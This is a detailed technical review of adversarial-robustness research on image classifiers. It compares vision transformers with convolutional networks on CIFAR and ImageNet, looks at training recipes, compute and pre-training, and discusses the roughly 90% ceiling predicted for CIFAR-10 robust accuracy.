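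Wu and colleagues got their best result with 90% generated images. They took this as a sign that transformers need more data than WideResNets, for which Wang and colleagues had used 80%. The evidence is weak, because the 90% mixture beat the 80% mixture by only 25 test images in single runs. Adding 50 million generated images also raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 by about 19 points, measured at the end of training. Without early stopping, both kinds of network depend heavily on generated images.

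The paper attributes the earlier failures to transformers overfitting small datasets. Mo and colleagues had seen the opposite, a network that could not fit its training images. Both may be right, since 40 epochs is short for a network starting from random weights and 1,000 epochs on 50,000 images is very long. Mo and colleagues' ViT-B also used larger patches, dividing each image into 64 4-by-4 patches, whereas ViT-B/2 uses 256 2-by-2 patches. Neither paper tests how much the smaller patches help.

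### Where the 74.97% comes from

The published results allow a fairly clean separation of the steps between the WRN-70-16 and the final transformer. All five networks in this table trained on the same 50 million generated images:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, 2,000 epochs | 93.25% | 70.69% | – |
| ViT-B/2, same β and label smoothing | 93.03% | 71.07% | +0.38 |
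| ViT-B/2, retuned β and label smoothing | 94.35% | 71.31% | +0.24 |
| ViT-L/2, 2,000 epochs | 94.75% | 72.17% | +0.86 |
| ViT-L/2, 10,000 epochs | 95.76% | 74.97% | +2.80 |

Changing the network and optimiser, with the TRADES weight β still at 5 and label smoothing at 0.1, lets the model classify 38 more test images correctly under attack. Retuning to β = 3 and label smoothing of 0.4 adds another 24, though Wu and colleagues appear to have compared these settings on the test set, so part of that gain could come from choosing the settings that happened to score best there. The retuning improved clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. At β = 2 the transformer reached 95.21% clean accuracy, 0.86 points higher than at β = 3, and 71.22% robust accuracy, only 0.09 points lower.

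The gain does not seem to come from the optimiser, at least for WideResNets. Wu and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 that reached 67.42% with Lion and 67.31% with SGD. They halved the learning rate and doubled the weight decay to keep the Lion run stable. They consider this smaller WideResNet representative of the WRN-70-16, which they lacked the resources to retrain.

The matching control on ViT-B/2 is less informative. With SGD, its clean accuracy was only 75.06%, and the paper gives no robust accuracy. That run used the learning rate from the WideResNet recipe. Mo and colleagues had trained ViT-B successfully with SGD and found it worked better than AdamW, a common optimiser for transformers, but they used pre-trained weights and clipped gradients. So SGD failed with these settings, but it might have worked with another learning rate or gradient clipping.

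About two thirds of the total gain comes from the longer training in the last row. The comparison doesn't include a WRN-70-16 trained for 10,000 epochs. Under Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law, processing five times as many images would lower the data term for that network from 0.109 to about 0.075, which corresponds to roughly two and a half points of accuracy. That estimate assumes mostly new images, and repeats would probably add less. Still, it is close to the 2.80 points that the transformer gained, so longer training may not help transformers much more than it helps wide residual networks.

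When Mo and colleagues trained ViT-B on only the 50,000 real images, going from 40 to 80 epochs made it no more robust and may have hurt it. Longer training did help with 50 million generated images, where ViT-B/2's robust accuracy rose from 71.31% at 2,000 epochs to 72.52% at 6,000.

### Against the strongest WideResNet

Wu and colleagues' tables compare the transformers with WideResNets up to 71.07% but leave out Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16. Wu and colleagues explain that this result appeared when most of their experiments were finished, covered only CIFAR-10, and used images that were not yet public. They discuss it in the text, and they extended the ViT-L/2 run to 10,000 epochs to match the WRN-94-16's training length.

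The paper does not define an epoch, but its training speed shows that one is about 50,000 images. The ViT-L/2 run processed 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI processors. At that speed, 10,000 epochs of 50,000 images take about 43 hours. If an epoch were a pass through all 50 million generated images, the run would have taken nearly five years. So the ViT-L/2 processed about 500 million images, the same number as the WRN-94-16.

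Networks trained on the same number of images can use different amounts of compute. A vision transformer applies nearly all its weights to every patch. ViT-B/2 applies 85 million weights at 257 positions (256 patches and one extra position that collects information for the final label), which takes about 21.85 billion multiplications per forward pass, each followed by an addition. The paper reports the same figure, evidently counting each multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, because its figure for the WRN-70-16 is half of what Bartoldson and colleagues' count implies. The next table counts multiplications and additions separately for all the networks and assumes each training image needs 27 forward passes. It leaves out the products between patches inside the attention modules, which would add about 5% to the transformers' totals.

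| Network | Parameters | Operations per image | Images processed | Training compute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 23 billion | 338 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 71.59% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 78 billion | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.69% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 106 billion | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.71% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 44 billion | 100 million | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 71.31% |
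| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 44 billion | 300 million | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 155 billion | 100 million | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 155 billion | 500 million | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 74.97% |

Wu and colleagues stress that ViT-B/2 beats the WRN-70-16 with a little over half the training compute and a third of the parameters. But the WRN-70-16 was too large for its budget. The better-proportioned WRN-82-8 has about as many parameters as ViT-B/2 and needs half as many operations to classify an image. Interpolating linearly between the two ViT-B/2 results on the logarithm of compute gives the transformer about 71.9% at the WRN-82-8's budget, 0.3 points above the WRN-82-8.

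The same calculation for ViT-L/2 gives about 74.3% at the WRN-94-16's compute budget, so roughly half of the transformer's 1.26-point lead remains. These figures are rough because each line is drawn through only two results, each from a single run. They also don't account for the transformers' disadvantage of training on fewer and slightly worse images. ViT-L/2 trained on each of its 50 million generated images about eight times, while the WRN-94-16 trained on each of its 300 million about one and a half times. Wu and colleagues expect their network to improve with the better images. This is plausible, but their paper doesn't test it.

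ViT-L/2 has fewer parameters than WRN-94-16 but needs almost 50% more operations to classify each image, so parameter counts are a poor guide to compute here.

The ViT-B/2 that processed 300 million images is also more robust than the ViT-L/2 that processed 100 million, and took less compute to train. Bartoldson and colleagues found that training a smaller WideResNet on more images can be a better use of compute, and transformers seem to follow the same pattern. They had left open whether this holds for transformers, and four runs are too few to fit a scaling law.

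The transformer's clearest advantage is on clean images, where ViT-L/2 reaches 95.76% accuracy and WRN-94-16 reaches 93.68%. Of the images each network classifies correctly when clean, the transformer still gets 78.3% right under attack and the WideResNet 78.7%. The transformer's answers are therefore no harder to change, and it is ahead under attack because it classifies more clean images correctly.

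Wu and colleagues offer a different explanation. They made heat maps of the regions each network relies on. The transformer's maps covered the whole object, while the WideResNet's concentrated on the centre. They conclude that the transformer has learned what the objects mean and that the WideResNet seems to memorise parts of them. A few heat maps from one visualisation method cannot support such a strong claim, particularly when the two networks keep almost the same share of their correct answers under attack.

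### CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, the two designs have nearly the same robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs of training. ViT-B/2 reaches 42.74% and the WRN-70-16 reaches 42.67%, a difference of seven test images, but the transformer needs only a little over half the compute. The transformer again has higher clean accuracy, at 77.92% against 75.22%.

On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 reaches 44.07% robust and 82.45% clean accuracy after 6,000 epochs. Its robust accuracy is 1.40 points above the WRN-70-16's, but it trained on three times as many images and used about six times the compute. There is no 2,000-epoch ViT-L/2 run on this dataset, and no WideResNet in the paper's comparison trained for 6,000 epochs, so the effects of size, design and training length cannot be separated. The clean accuracy is more impressive because it is almost as high as that of MixedNUTS, which needs a second, non-robust network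 to reach 83.08% and has about two points lower robust accuracy.

### How secure the result is

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings that RobustBench published in April 2026 do not include these transformers, so the scores come from Wu and colleagues' own AutoAttack runs. The paper gives the main score as 74.97% in its summary and 74.94% in its full results table, a difference of three images.

The score is likely to hold up against later attacks, because the network is a standard vision transformer with no added defensive layer, and plain adversarially trained networks have lost very little accuracy to such attacks. AutoAttack also seems to work normally on robust transformers. Debenedetti and colleagues tested an XCiT trained on ImageNet and found that the gradient-free Square Attack did not fool it on any image where the gradient attacks had failed. Its accuracy also fell smoothly towards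 zero as they raised ε, as expected when nothing obstructs an attack.

The paper gives no link to code or trained weights. Without the weights, other researchers would have to repeat the training to test the results, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too expensive for those with fewer resources.

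## What makes the leading ImageNet models robust?

Training contributes more than network design to the robustness of the leading ImageNet models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared six small networks. Better training raised the robust accuracy of each by 11.5 to 13.7 points, while the best and worst designs differed by only 5.5 points under the best training. Adding a very large number of photographs can raise robust accuracy by a similar amount. A vision transformer trained on more than a billion web images has a reported robust accuracy of 71.0%, about 11 points above the top model in the public ranking.

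### What changes from CIFAR

An ImageNet image at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR image, and the classifier must choose among 1,000 classes. The attacker can change each value by at most 4/255, half the limit used for CIFAR. The training set is about 26 times the size of CIFAR-10's, so even a basic run is long. A CIFAR-10 run of 200 epochs without added images processes 10 million images, while an ImageNet run of 300 epochs processes 384 million.

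To save compute, researchers attack each training image with one to three steps instead of ten, and they mostly use ordinary adversarial training instead of TRADES. With three steps, an image needs the equivalent of nine forward passes instead of 27. Three steps can still cover the full width of the allowed range, 2ε, if each step is 2ε/3, as in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

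Using so few steps seems to reduce robustness only slightly. When Singh and colleagues went from one step to two in a 50-epoch run, robust accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.5%. In longer runs, a third step added 0.7 percentage points for a small network and 0.14 for a larger one. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that few-step attacks worked better against a vision transformer trained with their recipe than against a conventional convolutional network, so these attacks gave the transformer harder examples to learn from.

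These savings keep the compute for the largest ImageNet runs within the range of the largest CIFAR runs. According to figures in Wang and colleagues' 2024 study of adversarial training at scale, Liu and colleagues' Swin-L needs about 69 billion operations for one forward pass on an image, counting multiplications and additions separately. With nine forward passes per image in each epoch, its 300 epochs took about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. That is slightly more than the WRN-82-8 needed on CIFAR-10 and about a sixth of what the WRN-94-16 needed.

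Testing also takes a lot of computation, which affects how far one can trust the published numbers. Most researchers run AutoAttack on the 5,000 validation images that RobustBench selected, but Liu and colleagues used 1,000 random images for their own comparisons. On those, their ConvNeXt-L has 78.8% clean and 60.1% robust accuracy, compared with 78.02% and 58.48% in the ranking. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, confirmed the higher figures on the same 1,000 images. The Swin-L also has higher robust accuracy on this sample, 62.3% compared with 59.56% in the ranking, so the sample seems slightly easier. Its scores are useful for comparing Liu and colleagues' networks with each other, but not with anyone else's.

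### From ResNets to transformers

The first robust ImageNet models were residual networks. A ResNet-50 from 2020 has a robust accuracy of 33.18%, and a version with wider layers has 38.12%.

Transformers were difficult to train at first. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of network designs and training techniques, reports that a ViT-B/16 failed to converge under standard adversarial training with the strong image augmentation that vision transformers normally use. It suggests that attacks and augmentation together made the images too hard to fit. Bai and colleagues (2021) avoided this by increasing the augmentation gradually. Their ViT-S reached 36.56%, only a point more than their ResNet-50, and they concluded that the two designs are about equally robust when their size and training match.

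The methods that helped transformers on CIFAR gave modest results on ImageNet. Mo and colleagues' recipe, which weakens the attack early in training, produced a ViT-B with 34.62% and a Swin-B with 38.61% robust accuracy after ten epochs of fine-tuning, according to the comparison in *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Debenedetti and colleagues did better with XCiT. They used only weak augmentation, raised ε gradually at the start, and applied strong weight decay. Their largest XCiT reached 47.60% with a one-step training attack, and a ConvNeXt-T trained similarly reached 44.40% with about a quarter of the parameters. They also reported that ConvNeXt training diverged with strong augmentation.

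Singh and colleagues found that strong augmentation works well if training starts from suitable weights, although the usual advice by 2022 was to keep augmentation weak.

### Starting weights, augmentation, training length and the stem

Singh and colleagues chose three designs that need about the same computation per image. ConvNeXt-T reduces the resolution in stages, as a ResNet does. ViT-S cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and keeps a 14-by-14 grid of positions throughout. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S keeps a fixed grid, as a vision transformer does, but uses convolutions instead of attention.

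They also tested each design with a different first stage, or stem. The standard stem cuts the image into separate patches and turns each into a list of features in a single step. A convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually with small overlapping filters. In ViT-S, four convolutional layers each halve the height and width, from 224 down to 14, so the rest of the network receives a grid of the usual size. ConvNeXt's standard stem uses smaller, 4-by-4 patches, so two convolutional layers are enough. The change adds at most 0.7 million parameters to these networks.

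The basic training in the next table is 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, with a two-step attack and random cropping as the only augmentation. Each column to the right adds one change and keeps the earlier ones. All figures are robust accuracies:

| Network | Basic training | Start from an ordinary model | Strong augmentation | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
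| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Starting adversarial training from a network already trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet adds 4.5 to 9.9 points. Such a network is not robust, but it already classifies clean images well, which helps early in adversarial training. It was trained on the same 1.28 million images, so the gain does not come from extra data. Starting from a network trained on the larger ImageNet-21K brought no further benefit.

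The strong augmentation combines random distortions, erased rectangles, CutMix, and Mixup, which blends two images. It added about five points to ConvNeXt-T but almost nothing to the other two designs within 50 epochs. Its benefit also depends on the starting weights, because training a ConvNeXt from random weights with strong augmentation failed. The table therefore doesn't show what augmentation would add on its own.

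Training for 300 epochs instead of 50 added about two points to ConvNeXt-T and four to six to the designs with a fixed grid. Singh and colleagues explain that strong augmentation makes the task harder, so the network needs more time to benefit from it. They did not run 300 epochs with weak augmentation, which might instead have caused the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues had seen on ImageNet.

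With random starting weights, the convolutional stem adds 2.6 points to ViT-S and 0.5 to ConvNeXt-T. At the end of the table, the gains are 4.1 and 0.9 points, but part of that could come from additional training, because Singh and colleagues had no pre-trained networks with the new stem. They added it to standard pre-trained networks and gave these another 100 epochs of ordinary training. For the larger ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-B, the stem added only 0.10 and 0.04 points after 50 epochs, while ViT-B still gained 2.6. A convolutional stem therefore mainly helps vision transformers resist l-infinity attacks, although it also makes small ConvNeXts much more robust to other perturbation types.

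Varying the weight decay or label smoothing around their default values did not affect robustness, and averaging the weights had almost no effect.

### The Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L recipe

Liu and colleagues reached similar scores by training ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT networks from random weights rather than from an ordinary model. They trained for 300 epochs with the AdamW optimiser, strong augmentation and a three-step attack. Their Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are both in the top five of the ImageNet ranking.

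They tested each part of the recipe on Swin-S, a smaller network of the same design, using their sample of 1,000 images:

| Training of Swin-S | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None of the additions | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| Random distortions added | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| Mixup added | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| Label smoothing added | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| Weight averaging added | 76.6% | 55.6% |

Three quarters of the 6.9-point gain comes from Mixup. It replaces two training images and their labels with a blend of both:

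$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

With λ = 0.7, a photograph of a dog and one of a truck become an image that is 70% dog and 30% truck, and the network is trained to give the two classes those probabilities. The program then attacks the blended image. Each photograph is blended with a different one each time, so the network almost never trains on the same image twice in 300 epochs, which makes the training set harder to memorise.

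The gain from Mixup is 52 images out of 1,000, which is too large to attribute to chance. The last two rows differ by only two images, so the effect of weight averaging is uncertain.

Increasing weight decay from zero to 0.1 lowered the network's robust accuracy from 55.4% to 53.7%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Gowal, Qin and colleagues had lost five points by turning weight decay off. Liu and colleagues suggest that strong augmentation and newer network designs already prevent overfitting, so weight decay only makes it harder for the network to learn.

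On CIFAR, generated images provide much of the variety that augmentation provides on ImageNet. Researchers train ImageNet models on the same photographs hundreds of times, so strong augmentation remains valuable.

### How much does the network design matter?

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, design seems to matter a great deal. On their 1,000 images, ViT-B has a robust accuracy of 49.7%, compared with 56.8% for ConvNeXt-B and 57.3% for Swin-B, and all three have similar numbers of parameters. But the gap depends heavily on the recipe, as other groups' results for networks of this size show. All of these scores are for RobustBench's 5,000 images at 224 by 224 pixels:

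| Network | Trained by | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal | 300 | 76.62% | 53.50% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 250 | 76.30% | 54.66% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Liu and colleagues | 300 | 76.02% | 55.82% |
| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 300 | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 250 | 75.18% | 56.28% |

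With a better recipe and the new stem, ViT-B is less than two points behind. The three networks at the bottom of the table are within half a point of each other (23 test images), although one uses attention and the others use convolutions. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B took fewer epochs of adversarial training than Liu and colleagues', but it needed ordinary training first.

Liu and colleagues attribute Swin's success to its combination of attention with a hierarchical layout, in which the resolution falls in stages. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that the layout matters more than the attention. Their hybrid, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, uses convolutions but keeps the fixed grid of a vision transformer. Its final robust accuracy is 44.2%, almost the same as ViT-S's 44.0% and well below ConvNeXt-T's 48.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the hybrid has about a fifth fewer parameters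 than ConvNeXt-T and starts from larger patches. The larger patches evidently explain part of the gap, since ViT-S nearly matches ConvNeXt-T once it has a convolutional stem.

Older residual networks are further behind. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-152 scored 46.7%, nine points less than Swin-S, which has somewhat fewer parameters. Some of this gap may come from training. Reznik and colleagues report that the ResNet-101 in the same study had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser.

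Model size has a clearer effect. With a convolutional stem and 50 epochs of training, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXts reached 47.5% robust accuracy with 29 million parameters, 52.4% with 50 million and 54.4% with 89 million. In Liu and colleagues' longer runs, roughly doubling the parameters from the base to the large size raised ConvNeXt from 55.82% to 58.48% and Swin from 56.16% to 59.56%. On CIFAR-10, gaining about three points took seven times as many parameters, so the same increase in size seems to help more on ImageNet, at least up to 200 million parameters.

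### Image size at test time

A user can resize an ImageNet photograph before classifying it, and the choice changes the score. A larger image shows more detail, but it also gives the attacker more numbers to alter by up to ε. Singh and colleagues tested their ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem at several sizes, without any further training:

| Test image size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
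|---|---|---|---|
| 192 × 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% |
| 224 × 224 (as in training) | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| 256 × 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% |
| 288 × 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 29.8% |
| 320 × 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% |

At 4/255, the extra detail in a larger image helps the network more than the extra freedom helps the attacker, until the image reaches about 256 or 288 pixels a side. At 8/255, the attacker starts to benefit more at a smaller size. All eight networks tested this way were more robust, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, at a larger image size than the one they were trained on. A gain of a point or two over another group's model could therefore come from image size alone.

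The last column also allows a rough comparison with CIFAR, where 8/255 is the usual limit. After another 25 epochs of training at 8/255, the network's robust accuracy at that limit was 33.2%, well above the previous best of 28.7% but far below the 73.71% record for CIFAR-10. When fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the network reached 58.17%, about a point more than a WRN-70-16 trained only on the original CIFAR images. Starting from a robust ImageNet model is thus much less effective on CIFAR-10 than adding millions of generated images.

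### What pre-training contributes

Singh and colleagues gained 4.5 to 9.9 points of robust accuracy by starting adversarial training from an ordinary model, but Liu and colleagues found almost no benefit in longer runs. Their Swin-B reached 57.4% when pre-trained normally on ImageNet-21K and 57.3% when started from random weights. The pre-trained network's robustness rose much faster, but by the 100th epoch it was about as robust as the network trained from scratch. The two results are compatible if ordinary pre-training mainly saves time, since Singh and colleagues measured the gain after only 50 epochs.

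The type of pre-training matters too. Starting from SimMIM, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, gave 55.9% robust accuracy. Starting a ViT-B from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, lowered robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%. Liu and colleagues think CLIP's image network had to rebuild its features after they separated it from the text network.

Xu and colleagues combine the task of filling in hidden patches with adversarial attacks. Their method, MIMIR, pre-trains a network in four steps:

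1. Cut each image x into patches and hide three quarters of them at random.
2. Attack the visible patches with one step that increases the reconstruction error.
3. Turn the attacked patches into features z with the network being trained, and reconstruct the original, unattacked image from z with a second, smaller network.
4. Update the weights to lower the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the information that z retains about the attacked image.

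The loss is

$$\big\|x-\hat x\big\|^2+\lambda\, I(x+\delta;\,z)$$

where x̂ is the reconstruction and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. After 800 epochs, Xu and colleagues discard the second network, add a classification layer and begin adversarial training with labels. Pre-training is relatively cheap per epoch because the main network processes only a quarter of each image.

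Xu and colleagues justify the penalty by assuming that the image and the perturbation are independent. The information in z would then split into a part about the image and a part about the perturbation. Good reconstruction needs the part about the image, so reducing the total would remove the part about the perturbation. They regard the assumption as mild for perturbations that don't depend on the image, but attacks, including the one they use in training, compute the perturbation from the image. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theory is.

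The MIMIR paper compares kinds of pre-training by fine-tuning a ViT-S for 100 epochs with a one-step attack. Robust accuracy was 31.40% without pre-training, 33.70% with ordinary pre-training, 35.64% with pre-training on masked images but no attack, and 37.22% with MIMIR. Judging by runs with a two-step attack, MIMIR's information penalty accounts for about 1.3 points. Changes to the fine-tuning helped more. Switching to an attack that adjusts its own step size raised robust accuracy from 38.16% to 42.86%, and tripling the number of epochs raised it to 46.10%.

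The next table compares MIMIR with the best earlier result for each network:

| Network | Earlier robust accuracy | With MIMIR |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.04% | 46.10% |
| ViT-B | 53.50% | 54.28% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.66% | 55.08% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60% | 48.76% |
| Swin-B | 56.16% | 55.90% |
| Swin-L | 59.56% | 59.68% |

Xu and colleagues report a larger gain for ViT-B, about four points, because they compare it with a network from Singh and colleagues and leave out the stronger one from Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal. MIMIR clearly helps only the smallest plain vision transformer. This makes sense if pre-training teaches a transformer which parts of an image belong together, since convolutions and Swin's small windows already partly build that in. The effect was much larger on CIFAR-10, where transformers have few images to learn from. MIMIR raised a ViT-S from 26.17% to 53.18%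 there without using any other dataset.

The Swin-L in the last row leads the ImageNet ranking by six test images. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it for 100 epochs, while Liu and colleagues adversarially trained their version for 300. MIMIR is therefore another way to reach the same robustness, and it could save compute if several tasks share one pre-trained network.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pre-trained networks as starting points for adapting a model to six small datasets, using ordinary adversarial training and TRADES with three ways of fine-tuning. It measured accuracy on clean images and under four kinds of perturbation, so its conclusions extend beyond l-infinity attacks. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pre-training on large datasets were often best. Adversarially pre-trained networks were clearly best when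 fine-tuning was limited to five epochs or to the last layer.

This supports the idea that starting weights matter less as adversarial training gets longer. The study also reports that adversarial pre-training has limited benefit for larger networks. This finding is less certain, because only five of the 40 networks had adversarial pre-training, and the largest networks in the study had about 90 million parameters.

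### Training on a billion web images

Training on more photographs does not make a network robust unless it also trains on attacked images. Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack at a range of perturbation sizes on networks trained only on unaltered images. Pre-training on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K made ViT somewhat more resistant and Swin less so, but all of these networks were less robust than the adversarially trained ones.

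The highest reported ImageNet robustness scores come from AdvXL, a method by Wang and colleagues that combines adversarial training with far more photographs. They found that ViT-H was much more robust than ViT-L only when trained on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset. They then moved to DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion captioned web images filtered from 12.8 billion.

Training on so many images at full size with a three-step attack would have taken about 20 times as much compute, so they divided training into stages:

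1. The network processes 5.12 billion images, about four passes through the collection, at 84 by 84 pixels and with a two-step attack. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, each image has only 36 patches instead of 256.
2. It then trains on 38.4 million images, equivalent to 30 epochs of ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels with a three-step attack.
3. It finishes with 6.4 million images at 336 by 336 pixels.

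Experiments with a ViT-B on ImageNet support this division. Training at 112 by 112 pixels before a short full-size stage cut the compute of the first stage by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding three quarters of the patches instead, as MIMIR does, gave only 46.5%. Using one, two or three attack steps in the first stage gave about 52.5% in each case. Without the second stage, the network reached only 39.3%.

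Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL needs a different loss in the first stage. A fixed text network from a CLIP-style model turns each caption into a list of numbers t, and the image network learns to produce a matching list a. For a batch of n pairs, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}\right)$$

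The left fraction is the probability of choosing the correct image for a caption, and the right fraction is the probability of choosing the correct caption for an image. The learned constant τ controls how sharply these probabilities respond to differences in similarity. The attack changes the image to worsen its match with the caption, and the weight update then improves the match.

ViT-H reached 68.2% robust accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack before the third stage when the extra images came from DataComp-1B, compared with 60.5% when they came from ImageNet-21K. The DataComp run also processed more than six times as many images in the first stage and used almost five times the compute, so the improvement may come from more varied photographs, longer training or both. Wang and colleagues had found diminishing returns from longer training on ImageNet alone, which suggests that the new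 photographs were necessary.

The final AutoAttack results on RobustBench's 5,000 images were:

| Network | Extra photographs | Relative training compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L (Liu and colleagues) | none | 1 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ViT-H/14 (AdvXL) | 1.3 billion | 7.5 | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | 1.3 billion | 12 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

ViT-g has about a billion parameters. It needs 60% more training compute than ViT-H and is 1.2 points more robust, so ViT-H already achieves most of the improvement over Swin-L. The third stage may also have helped. ViT-H's final score under AutoAttack is higher than its earlier score under PGD, a weaker attack, though Wang and colleagues may have measured the two on different images.

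Better clean accuracy explains only part of the gain. The answers of AdvXL's ViT-g are also harder to change. Under attack, it still correctly classifies about 85% of the images it gets right when they are clean, compared with about 76% for Swin-L. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the best transformer kept almost the same share as the best WideResNet.

The advantage of ConvNeXt over plain vision transformers also disappears with this much data. When trained on ImageNet alone with AdvXL's two-stage recipe, ConvNeXt-B reached 54.2% accuracy under the PGD attack and ViT-B reached 52.5%. With 400 million web images added, ViT-L reached 62.2% and ConvNeXt-L reached 58.5%. ViT-L is the larger network, which may account for some of that lead. The reversal still fits the idea that transformers benefit more from additional images because they have to learn structure that is built into convolutional networks.

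In May 2026, RobustBench's documentation did not list AdvXL's networks among its downloadable ImageNet models, the best of which scored 59.68%. Wang and colleagues followed RobustBench's test procedure and released the weights of both networks, so others can attack them without repeating the training. Both networks are plain vision transformers with no added defensive layer, which makes a large fall in their scores under further attacks less likely. But their scores don't show that AdvXL is a better way to train on ImageNet itself, because RobustBench's leading models were trained on about a thousandth as many photographs.

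### Would generated images help?

None of these ImageNet recipes adds images from a generative model. Generated images led to large gains on CIFAR, but for several reasons it is uncertain whether they would do the same on ImageNet.

The first obstacle to using generated data on ImageNet is the number of images needed. The best CIFAR-10 WideResNets were trained on at least a thousand generated images for every real one. At a thousand to one, ImageNet would need 1.28 billion generated images, each with 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image. AdvXL shows that training on about that many images is possible, but someone would have to generate and store them first, whereas web photographs already exist.

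The generator would also have to learn 1,000 classes from about 1,280 photographs each, compared with 5,000 per class on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, a generator trained on all of ImageNet helped far more than one trained only on TinyImageNet's images. Researchers might need a generator trained on a much larger collection to get a similar benefit on ImageNet. They would then be using external photographs indirectly, and would have to show that the generated images were more useful than the photographs themselves.

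Generated images might also add less because strong augmentation already limits overfitting on ImageNet. A fair test would train one network, such as ConvNeXt-B, on ImageNet alone, on ImageNet plus more photographs, and on ImageNet plus generated images, with the full recipe and the same number of image presentations each time. The runs would have to be long, because larger generated sets helped more on CIFAR-10 when training was longer.

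## Why does CIFAR-10 robustness appear to level off near 90%?

Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will stop rising at about 90%, even for an enormous network trained on unlimited perfect images. They also had people classify the attacked images that fooled their record network, and estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%. They explain both figures by arguing that some attacks change a picture so much that it no longer shows the object named in its label. The human study is good evidence that this happens, so 100% is probably the wrong target. But the 90% figure is uncertain, and people can still classify most of the attacked images that fool the network.

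### The constant in the scaling law

As the network and dataset grow, the law's size and data terms shrink towards zero, leaving only the floor. With perfect images, the floor is the constant E, which Bartoldson and colleagues fitted as 0.48.

They fitted the straight line that converts loss into accuracy to the results of networks trained on their best images:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\times\text{loss}$$

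A loss of 0.48 gives an accuracy of 89.8%. This is for their 40-step PGD attack, so the AutoAttack figure would be about a point lower. The next table applies the same line to the floors from their different fits:

| Formula | Generated images | Floor | Limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main formula | perfect (FID 0) | 0.48 | 90% |
| Main formula, refitted with the runs first left out | perfect (FID 0) | 0.49 | 89% |
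| Formula with a data quality bottleneck | perfect (FID 0) | 0.52 | 87% |
| Main formula | best available (FID 1.65) | 0.56 | 84% |
| Formula with a data quality bottleneck | best available (FID 1.65) | 0.63 | 79% |

After allowing for the weaker attack, the limit with the images actually available is therefore only about four to nine points above the record of 73.71%.

All of these limits are far outside the range of the data. The lowest loss the main formula gives for any run in the fit is about 0.73, which corresponds to 71% accuracy. The straight line also can't hold all the way down to zero loss, because there it gives an accuracy of 126%.

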